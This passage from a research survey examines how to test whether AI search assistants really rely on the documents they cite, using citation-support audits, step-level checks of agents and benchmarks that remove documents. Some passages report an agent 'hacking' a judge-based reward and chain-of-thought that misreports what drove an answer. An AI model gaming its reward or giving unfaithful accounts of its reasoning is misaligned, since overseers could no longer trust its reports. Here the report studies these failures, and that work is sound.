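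Other accounts differ. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, in which a person bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. On this account, Sally does not base her belief on her reasons. The account is close to a test that removes the document. Marshall Swain's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is broader than McCain's because it also includes reasons that did not cause the belief but would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent.

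The table applies these accounts to a system that could have taken its answer from either memory or a document.

| Account | Both contributed, and each was enough | Memory produced the answer, with the document in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test, or the dispositional account in Bondy | Document not used | Document not used |
| Halpern and Pearl | Document used | Document not used |
| Halpern's later version | Document used only as part of a joint cause | Document not used |
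| Swain | Document used | Document used |

Swain's account is too generous for citations, because it would allow citing a source that played no part in the answer. The removal test is too strict. Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany but also checks an atlas can honestly cite the atlas, even though they would have given the same answer without it. Halpern and Pearl's original definition fits this case best, but applying it requires knowing which routes to the answer were active, and removing documents doesn't reveal that.

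### Missing, contradictory and unreliable evidence

A tester who changes the evidence also needs to decide how the system should respond. Suppose an assistant answers a question about annual leave with "25 days [1]", and the tester then removes the cited policy page. The assistant could repeat the figure from memory, with or without a warning, or decline to answer.

Wallat and colleagues hold that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. Zhang and Li report two scores for cases where evidence has gone missing. One gives credit if the agent either changes its answer or states that the data do not support an answer, and the other gives credit only for the statement. A stricter rule might require the assistant to decline to answer. These four rules classify the same responses differently.

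| Response after the page is removed | No false citation | Change or warning | Warning | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25 days" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "30 days" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "25 days, from memory. I couldn't find the current policy." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "I couldn't find the current policy." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The "30 days" response shows why Zhang and Li need both scores. A changed answer suggests that the original depended on the page, but an unsupported guess is a poor response to missing evidence. The answer labelled as coming from memory is arguably the most helpful of the four if last year's policy is a reasonable guide, although a system that gives medical doses should probably decline to answer.

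In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a biological dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The answer received full marks on the benchmark, but it would fail under a rule that requires the answer to change or include a warning when evidence is removed. However, as Zhang and Li point out, deleting the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others in place. An agent that used this remaining evidence to rule out the other options would still have based its answer on the data.

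When a document contradicts a system's memory, the right response depends on the question. A company's policy page determines how much leave its employees get, so the system should follow it. An encyclopedia article only reports facts and can be wrong. If an article names Bonn as the capital of Germany and the system repeats the claim, the system has followed its document but given a false answer. It would pass a test of evidence use but fail a test of factual accuracy. The tester can avoid this conflict by asking what the capital is according to the document, but the system might then use its documents more than it would for an ordinary question.

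Unreliable documents create a similar problem. If the policy page gives 280 days of leave, a good assistant might reply that the figure is probably a misprint and that last year's allowance was 28. That reply takes the page into account, but a test that looks only for "280" would count it as a failure. A fairer test would check whether the warning disappears when the page gives a believable figure. A tester could also attribute the same text to an anonymous forum post instead of the personnel department, to see whether the system gives it less weight.

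### Conditions for judging the tests

The experiments in the following sections can be held against these conditions:

- **Access.** The model had the cited document in its input when it produced the claim.
- **Support.** The document supports the claim.
- **Response to content.** Changing the relevant content changes the answer, or produces a warning, more often than rerunning the system does.
- **Stability.** Moving, rewording or copying the passage, or adding irrelevant documents, leaves the answer and citation as they were, apart from ordinary variation between runs.
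- **Other sources.** If removing a document has no effect, the tester has checked whether memory or another document could have supplied the answer.
- **Route.** A claim that the answer came from the document and not from memory rests on something that would differ between the two.
- **A stated rule.** The tester has decided in advance how the system should respond to missing, contradictory or unreliable evidence.

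## Checking citations and written reasoning after the fact

Someone who has only the record of a finished run can check whether the cited documents support the answer. If the record includes the agent's reasoning, they can also check whether that reasoning fits the documents and the answer. These checks don't require changing the system, so they work on commercial products whose prompts and documents outsiders cannot change. Software can run them on tens of thousands of claims.

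### Scoring citation support

A language model usually starts by splitting the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. For example, "It opened in 1986" becomes "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986". Software pairs each claim with the passages cited for it, and an entailment check tests whether a passage supports the claim. Roughly, a passage entails a claim if anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim too. Either a small classifier trained on pairs of texts or a general language model with instructions can do this check.

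Many classifiers return separate probabilities for entailment and contradiction. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, combine them into one score for an answer $a$ and a passage $c$:

$$\text{faith}(a, c) = P(\text{entail}) - P(\text{contradict}).$$

Suppose an assistant claims that leave requests need two weeks' notice. A page that asks for one week might get 0.03 for entailment and 0.92 for contradiction, which gives a score of −0.89. A page that doesn't mention notice might get 0.02 and 0.04, which gives a score of −0.02. Neither page supports the claim, but only the one with the strongly negative score gives a reason to think the claim is false.

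Two measures summarise the verdicts for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages support, and citation precision is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim. Papers differ on details, such as whether two passages can jointly support a claim, and some compute recall differently. Saxena and colleagues, for example, counted how many reference citations a system reproduced. The table gives a worked example using an invented answer about annual leave.

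| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages state | Claim supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get 28 days of leave | 1, 2 | Both give 28 days | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Unused days expire on 31 March | 1, 3 | Page 3 gives this date; page 1 doesn't mention expiry | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Requests need two weeks' notice | 4 | One week | No | 0 of 1 |
| Part-time staff get a proportional share | None | | No | None |

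Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the assistant had made only the top two claims, recall would be 100% and precision 75%. Attaching every page to every claim could raise recall but would lower precision, so evaluators report both. An assistant that remembered the 28-day figure from training would get the same scores as one that read it on page 1.

Sources can also support a claim only in part, or disagree about it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses five labels. A claim is "clear" if a source directly supports it, "vague" if the support is broader or less specific, "ambiguous" if sources conflict, "incorrect" if a source contradicts it, and "omitted" if no source addresses it. One summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the craft would only loop around it, so that claim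 was incorrect. Another gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but its sources gave only the 2025 ceremony's end time and a typical running time. Xu and colleagues call that claim vague and count it as supported, though a stricter judge might not.

### Audits of deployed products

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published an early study of the verifiability of generative search engines. Several recent audits examine Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-generated summaries that appear above the search results.

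At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi put the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. GPT-5 compared the answers with the reference answers, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited text. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the resulting article, gives the figures for 4,326 searches. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers with links that did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% (Oumi's own figure for Gemini 3 is 39%), a decline that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

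A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Wrong reference answers would distort the accuracy figures more than the support figures, because the support check doesn't use them. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about 3% of each other. A bigger reservation is that one unsupported aside keeps a summary from counting as "fully supported", even if its main answer has a good source.

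The audit by Xu and colleagues shows the effect of that rule. It used searches that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 produced an overview, and the researchers checked 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, but because the average overview made about thirteen claims, only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every one. The other 11.0% of claims lacked support, most often because no source mentioned them (7.0% of all claims). In other cases, a source contradicted the claim (2.7%) or sources disagreed with each other (1.4%).

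*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results for health questions. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check about half of them against a cited page. The judging model, an open version of HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the statements that could be checked. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

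Another 4,996 statements were factual claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues report these separately, so 47.1% is closer to a precision score. Counting the uncited claims as failures, as a recall score would, lowers the share to 33%.

The same researchers measured accuracy separately, using GPT-4.1 to apply the physicians' marking schemes. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. In 2,065 cases the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews in those cases contained at least one. The overviews did well on emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. These results are for a general search product. A tool built for clinicians, with its own document collection, could do better or worse.

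Agnoli and colleagues found support for about half of the statements they checked, while Xu and colleagues found it for 94.8% of health claims. Xu's figure comes from only 74 overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues point out that Xu's questions were much simpler and that the two audits used different judges. Xu's judge also compared each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli's looked only at the pages attached to that statement, so a correct claim with a misplaced citation would pass Xu's audit but fail Agnoli's. Oumi, which found support for 67% of claims, was strict in another way, because it used only the text fragments that Google's links point to and not the whole page. We therefore can't tell from these percentages whether AI Overviews got better or worse between the audits.

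Human judges found similar problems in answers about news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

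Sourcing problems in this study include giving no sources and making unverifiable statements about sources, so subtracting the 31% from 100% does not give a precision score. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people wouldn't ask for this, and it gave the assistants another way to fail. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a satirical Radio France programme and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The assistants may have improved since. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with any significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone.

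Deep-research products, which run many searches and write long reports, vary just as widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80% across these products and generative search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two other benchmarks. On 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Weaker checks can overrate such products, since *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and on-topic pages can mask factual failures. Even a proper entailment check doesn't test whether the source is reliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark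 follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

### Errors of the judging models

A judging model can reject a claim that its source supports, or accept one that it doesn't. Researchers estimate how often this happens by labelling a sample by hand, and they can then correct the overall figure. Let $p$ be the true share of supported claims, $s$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The judge will accept a share

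$$q = ps + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Agnoli and colleagues labelled 100 statements and judged 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, so $s = 0.761$, and 3 of the other 33, so $f = 0.091$. With the observed $q = 0.471$, the formula gives 0.567, matching the corrected figure of 56.7% that they report. The correction is large because HallOumi rejected about a quarter of the statements that people accepted. The corrected figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%, because it relies on only 100 labels.

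Xu and colleagues found better agreement between their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, and their annotators, who upheld 98 of 100 verdicts. They sampled 20 verdicts for each of the five labels. This design tests the three kinds of failure well, and the annotators upheld all 60 of those verdicts. It is a weaker test of the claims that the judge accepted. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts overstated the support, so the true error rate for that label could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. The label covers 82,933 claims, so the judge could have accepted many unsupported ones, although some of its errors may only be vague support labelled as clear.

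Other errors come from the material given to the judge. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues instead set aside 2,618 statements as indeterminate, many because a cited page was unreadable. In Xu and colleagues' study, only 48% of the claims in the climate category passed, mostly because figures on weather pages had changed between when Google wrote the overview and when the researchers' software read the page. The model that split the overviews into claims also made mistakes. In 100 overviews checked by hand, only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, which were never checked against a source.

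Oumi's validation is the most limited. It checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi also sells tools for building such models, so it has an interest in the result. However, the increase between October and February is harder to attribute to a biased judge, because the same kind of judge scored both rounds.

Grading accuracy is no easier than grading support. On 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of a physician to grade answers, but the disagreement among physicians also makes their judgments an imprecise standard.

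### Checking the steps of a search agent

An evaluator can apply the same idea to the steps a search agent takes between question and answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures and a training method, VERITAS, that rewards agents for scoring well on them. The question about the perfume Curious illustrates what each measure checks.

- **Think-Search** asks whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it. If the agent writes that it needs Britney Spears's birthplace and then searches for that, it passes.
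- **Information-Think** asks whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results. The agent passes if it notes that the biography gives McComb, Mississippi, and fails if it ignores or contradicts the biography.
- **Think-Answer** asks whether the final answer follows from the last block of reasoning. If that block settles on McComb and the agent answers "Houston", it fails.

Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the queries and the use of search results. For the final answer, they mainly used a simpler rule, which checks whether the words of the answer appear in the reasoning before it. They applied these measures to Search-R1, ReSearch and the agent DeSA, all trained with rewards based on outcomes. The table gives the results, in percent, for models of about seven billion parameters on HotpotQA. One row shows a version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for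 correct format.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The four agents differ by only three points in exact-match accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that score would consider them nearly interchangeable. Their other scores differ by as much as 79 points. Claude judged that even the best agent used its search results properly less than 60% of the time.

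Zhou and colleagues conclude that all the agents they evaluated choose queries that fit their reasoning. That is true of Search-R1 and ReSearch, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with DeSA's score of 25.6% here, or with the 36.1% that a smaller version scored.

The scores also depend on how they are measured. On Natural Questions, a set of simpler questions, the word-matching rule counted 80.8% of Search-R1's answers as following from its reasoning, while an entailment classifier counted 58.3%. When Zhou and colleagues read the disagreements, they found that the classifier often rejected short answers that the reasoning did support. It had been trained on pairs of full statements, not on short answers such as "McComb". The word-matching rule can also reject supported answers when the wording differs. For example, it would reject "the US" if the reasoning said "America".

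### Training on the step checks

To see whether agents could learn to do better, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Search-R1 with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}},$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ pays for an exactly matching answer. They left out Think-Search because Search-R1 already did well on it. Asking Claude to judge every attempt would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its verdicts on the use of search results. This smaller judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

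On average across seven question sets, Information-Think rose from 60.8% to 69.3% and Think-Answer from 80.8% to 87.0%, which the paper reports as relative gains of about 14% and 7.7%. Exact matches also rose, from 43.1% to 44.5%. The use of search results improved very unevenly. Its score rose from 76.2% to 92.9% on Natural Questions but barely moved from 34.9% on 2Wiki, which requires several steps.

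However, the small judge model that scored Information-Think after training had also supplied the reward, so an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would score better without reading more carefully. Zhou and colleagues argue that they avoided such circularity by using a different Claude model from the one that labelled the small judge's training data, but that safeguard applies to their scores for existing agents, not to the gain from training. The rise in exact matches is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the small judge, but it is only 1.4 points.

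Something like this happened in a variant where the extra reward for using search results applied from the start. Its Information-Think score reached 76.6%, compared with 69.7% for the agent trained with the same reward introduced gradually, but it gave fewer correct answers (43.3% against 44.7%). Zhou and colleagues describe this as the agent learning to "hack" the reward. To prevent this, they rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the training data, then phased in the other rewards over the next half pass.

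### Reasoning that misreports the cause

The version of Search-R1 with a format reward shows that an agent can use documents without writing about them. After receiving search results, it often wrote only what it still needed to find and searched again, until it reached the limit and had to answer. Across the seven question sets, its final reasoning contained the answer only 15.0% of the time. Yet it answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, far more than the counterpart trained without search, so the documents must have supplied many of those answers. They were still in the model's input when it wrote the answer, so they could affect it even if the reasoning never mentioned them. A low Information-Think score may therefore mean only that the agent didn't write down what it took from the documents.

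Conversely, a high score doesn't show that an agent needed the evidence it cited. Zhang and Li's proof implies that an agent that would have answered "McComb" without the Spears biography could write exactly the same reasoning as one that needed the biography.

Researchers have studied this problem in models that write out their reasoning without searching. One approach is to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. If someone changes "McComb" to "Houston" in the agent's last block of reasoning and the agent still answers "McComb", that step did not determine the answer. Zhou and colleagues review this work, including studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023), Lanham and colleagues (2023) and Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), and conclude that written steps do not necessarily reveal what caused the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*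 (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Zhou and colleagues add that training on outcomes often produces reasoning that doesn't match the final answer.

That literature shows that written reasoning can mislead, but it does not measure how often this happens in search agents, which may copy from retrieved text more readily than they would reconstruct a chain of logic. Reading a trajectory is still a good way to find errors, such as a query for the wrong singer or a misread date.

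### Supported answers and their origins

After a run has finished, we can learn most about where an answer came from when it disagrees with the cited source. In May 2025, Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, asked ChatGPT who the pope was. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) records that ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, although the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. The answer can't have come from the source's information about the current pope, and probably came from training data that predated Francis's death. If Francis had still been alive, the same process would have produced a correct answer with a supporting citation, and neither an accuracy score nor an entailment check would have found anything wrong.

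Citation checks are still worth running, because they identify claims that readers can confirm on the cited page. They also catch claims that contradict the cited page, which suggests that the system misread the page or didn't follow it. But a pass provides little evidence that the system used the page.

The health audit illustrates how little can be inferred from checking citations after the fact. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's sources supported it and its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest, at 40.4% against 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written the answers from memory, that the sources may have been out of date or at odds with medical consensus, or that Google's system may have added citations after writing the answer.

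The marking scheme could also explain the result. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and an overview can leave out an important warning while citing a good source for everything it includes. Errors by the two judging models would weaken any correlation further. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between their explanations, and that doing so would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

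## Taking away the documents, or the help of memory

The simplest way to change what a system can draw on is to test it with and without retrieval, the comparison that Agnoli and colleagues call for. A tester can instead keep the documents and choose questions that the system cannot answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) does both.

### Scores without documents

The researchers first tested six recent models without any tools on four benchmarks. The main one, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. Each model had four attempts per question, and its pass@4 score is the share of questions it got right at least once. Across the four benchmarks, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 230 billion parameters, had the highest score on BrowseComp, 44.5%.

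Pass@4 makes memory look more dependable than it is, because a model needs only one correct answer in four attempts. If MiniMax had the same chance $p$ of answering every question correctly in one attempt, its pass@4 would be $1-(1-p)^4$, and a $p$ of only 13.7% would produce its score of 44.5%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so its average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 13.7% to 44.5%. The prompt also told the models to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, so the scores measure what a model can produce from memory when pressed to answer.

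Closed-book scores also vary greatly between models. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested eleven systems without search on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort scored 69% and Search-R1 scored 32%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, no system scored above 2%. *DeepStress* attributes these low scores to documents too recent for current models to know, but the models in *LiveBrowseComp* scored 20 to 44% on the same benchmark. Those models were mostly much larger, and the extra attempts and the pressure to guess probably helped too. *DeepStress* advises against evaluating search agents on HotpotQA without a closed-book baseline, and this evidently applies to BrowseComp-Plus as well.

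### Searching an index without the answer

The next experiment kept the search tool but removed the useful documents. BrowseComp-Plus labels the documents for each question as evidence, other supporting material, irrelevant documents, or "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't help. The researchers built a search index from only the irrelevant documents and hard negatives, so nothing the agents found would support the right answer. The table gives pass@4 in percent.

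| Model | Closed-book | Searching without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools at all. The researchers argue that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer. They conclude that agents form hypotheses from memory and use search mainly to confirm them, a pattern they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

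However, the result counts against the simplest version of that worry, in which agents ignore their documents and answer from memory. Such agents would have scored about 26% in both conditions. Scores most likely fell because the retrieved text, or the lack of support in it, changed the agents' answers.

Whether the fall is a failure depends on what the agents answered instead. Under some of the earlier rules for missing evidence, an agent should decline to answer when it finds no support. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that must quote a supporting sentence or abstain. If the assistant worked perfectly, it would score 0 on this index because it was grounded. An agent that took a wrong name from a hard negative would also score 0.

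*LiveBrowseComp* does not separate these cases, because its judging model marks each response only as correct or incorrect and counts a response without a definite answer as incorrect. The closed-book prompt required a guess, while the default search prompt instructed agents to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and "avoid unsupported speculation". Some of the fall may therefore be due to the instructions rather than the documents, although the Kimi models, which had a different search prompt, also scored much lower.

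Wording can have effects this large. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models respond to a suggested answer when the evidence is neutral. A confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points, and an insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points.

Rousseau and colleagues do separate the outcomes. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document per query, and in one condition every document concerned an unrelated question. The table gives the percentage results for four systems on HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus combined. SpiqaDR is a small agent trained to search scientific literature.

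| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 31.2 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 24.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 70.0 |
| SpiqaDR | 4.5 | 52.2 | 38.0 | 5.2 |
| Search-R1 | 14.5 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

A test that recorded only correct answers would score high-effort GPT-5-mini only a little above Search-R1, but GPT-5-mini answered about one question in twenty wrongly, compared with four in five for Search-R1. Bad documents only partly explain why GPT-5-mini left questions unanswered, since it also ran out of searches on 32% of questions when all the documents were good.

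Abstention rates need the same kind of baseline. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the key passage for each question, along with any other passage they could find that gave the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then declined to answer 47% of the questions. But every model they tested declined only 5 to 10 points more often than it did with the passage in place, so most refusals had little to do with the deletion. Training Qwen2.5-7B with an exact-match reward cut its abstention rate from 47% to between 3 and 14%, which may explain why Search-R1 never declined in the table above.

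A fairer version of the blocked-search experiment would use one prompt throughout, let agents decline to answer, and count refusals separately. It could also include a search tool that returns nothing, to distinguish the effect of misleading documents from the effect of finding no support.

### Where the queries came from

To explain the fall, *LiveBrowseComp* examined the agents' trajectories on BrowseComp-Plus and traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. It classed the query as model-originated if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

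They also measured how often agents used the supporting documents they found, counting a retrieval as used if the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates for four models ranged from 24.7% (GLM 5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2).

The query figures suggest that agents often guess and then check, which is a reasonable way to search. BrowseComp questions give vague clues about something they don't name, and a person might also think of candidates and look them up. If an agent guesses a singer, reads her biography and drops the guess because her birthplace doesn't fit, the biography has determined its next step. The two categories also don't clearly cover queries that an agent builds from the wording of the question.

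The measured rate of evidence use may be too low. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward showed that an agent can use a document without writing about it. An agent may also return to a page after more than three rounds, which the measure would miss. Because the measure counts retrievals, an agent that finds three supporting documents and relies on one would score 33%, even though its answer rests on evidence. The rate can also be too high, since an agent can mention evidence that had no effect on its answer.

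### Questions too recent to remember

The opposite design keeps the documents and removes the help of memory. The researchers built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, of 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They took events from six regularly updated databases, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events and answers that might change. Paid annotators then wrote the questions. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, giving clues about its themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

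Reviewers checked that each answer was correct and, as far as they could tell, the only one possible. They discarded a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones in the chain of evidence.

All eleven models tested scored below 2% closed-book. With search, their average scores per attempt ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results table range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6.

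The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memory's help, because human searchers solved about the same share of questions on both benchmarks (30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones) in similar amounts of time. But if memory had only supplied missing answers, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have lost the most. MiniMax M2.5, which scored 44.5% closed-book, lost 32.4 points, while Kimi K2.5, which scored 19.7%, lost 30.1. Memory may also help an agent decide what to search for, which a closed-book score doesn't measure.

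Other differences between the benchmarks could have contributed. The search service that all the agents used may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites an Anthropic report that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. Agents may have remembered some of these answers or found them on the web, which would inflate the BrowseComp scores.

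EvoBrowseComp has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers rest on information from after 1 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without, so a model can sometimes answer recent questions without search. The clues can allow a good guess, and the questions include some older facts. Wang and colleagues generated the questions automatically. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 400 and found that 87.8% passed every quality check.

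### How quickly recent questions age

A benchmark of recent facts prevents models from answering from memory only until developers train them on newer data. The facts in LiveBrowseComp date from the first months of 2026, so a model trained on data from that summer could have learned them. The researchers also published the benchmark, so its answers could also enter training data. A closed-book score below 2% therefore applies only to the models tested, and anyone who tests a newer model needs to measure it again.

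New questions make the benchmark useful again, but paying human annotators is expensive. Automated methods such as EvoBrowseComp's are cheaper, and *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also generates questions automatically, from recent news. Both methods still require checks that the generated questions are sound.

Correct answers can also change before any model has learned them. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, the correct answers to 70% of the questions changed over three consecutive days. The benchmark stores each question as a program that looks up the current answer. LiveBrowseComp avoids this problem by excluding facts that are likely to change, so it doesn't test whether an agent detects such changes.

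### Invented facts

Invented facts stay useful for testing longer, because no model can have learned them and a tester can always generate more. Zhang and Li hide gene names for a similar reason. In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues started from the introductions of 100 texts, mostly from Wikipedia, on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They marked the names, numbers and dates in each text and wrote twelve questions about it. Software then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing every marked item with another of the same type, following rules that kept totals adding up and events in order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and people checked them all, changing almost half of the questions and answers.

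In one fictitious document, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council is formed in 1949, and the question asks how many years passed between the two events. A model has to do the same subtraction as in the factual version, but with new names and years. The substitutions change the answers to some questions but not others, and a third group of questions asks for information that the document doesn't contain.

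Nine models received one document and one question at a time, with an instruction to use only the document. All nine were less accurate overall on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference.

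If the models had skipped the document and recalled the original fact, many of their wrong answers should have matched the real-world answers. Only 1.0 to 3.2% of their errors on these reasoning questions did. In a further test with four models, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names, which might trigger memories, and changed only the numbers and dates. Still, only about 2 to 3% of errors matched the real-world answers.

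The models therefore mostly relied on the documents, and familiarity helped them indirectly. They might process a text more easily when its subject is familiar, or the invented names might be harder to process. Tighidet and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. For one model, they checked whether documents whose names were more common in its training data showed larger falls, and found no clear relationship.

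The loss of a few points here is much smaller than the average loss of 28.6 points from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp. The models and questions differ, but the difference in task may also matter, since MemoReason supplies the document and LiveBrowseComp makes agents find it. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which pairs real documents with synthetic counterparts, offers some support for this explanation. When models were given the relevant text, they did at least as well with synthetic documents as with real ones. Combining retrieval with reasoning narrowed the advantage of real documents, mainly by improving retrieval. Memory may therefore matter more for finding a document than for reading it.

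### From averages to single answers

All these comparisons measure how much a system depends on documents or memory on average. They cannot usually identify the source of a particular answer. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions closed-book and a share $s$ with search, the share $b$ that it answers both ways satisfies

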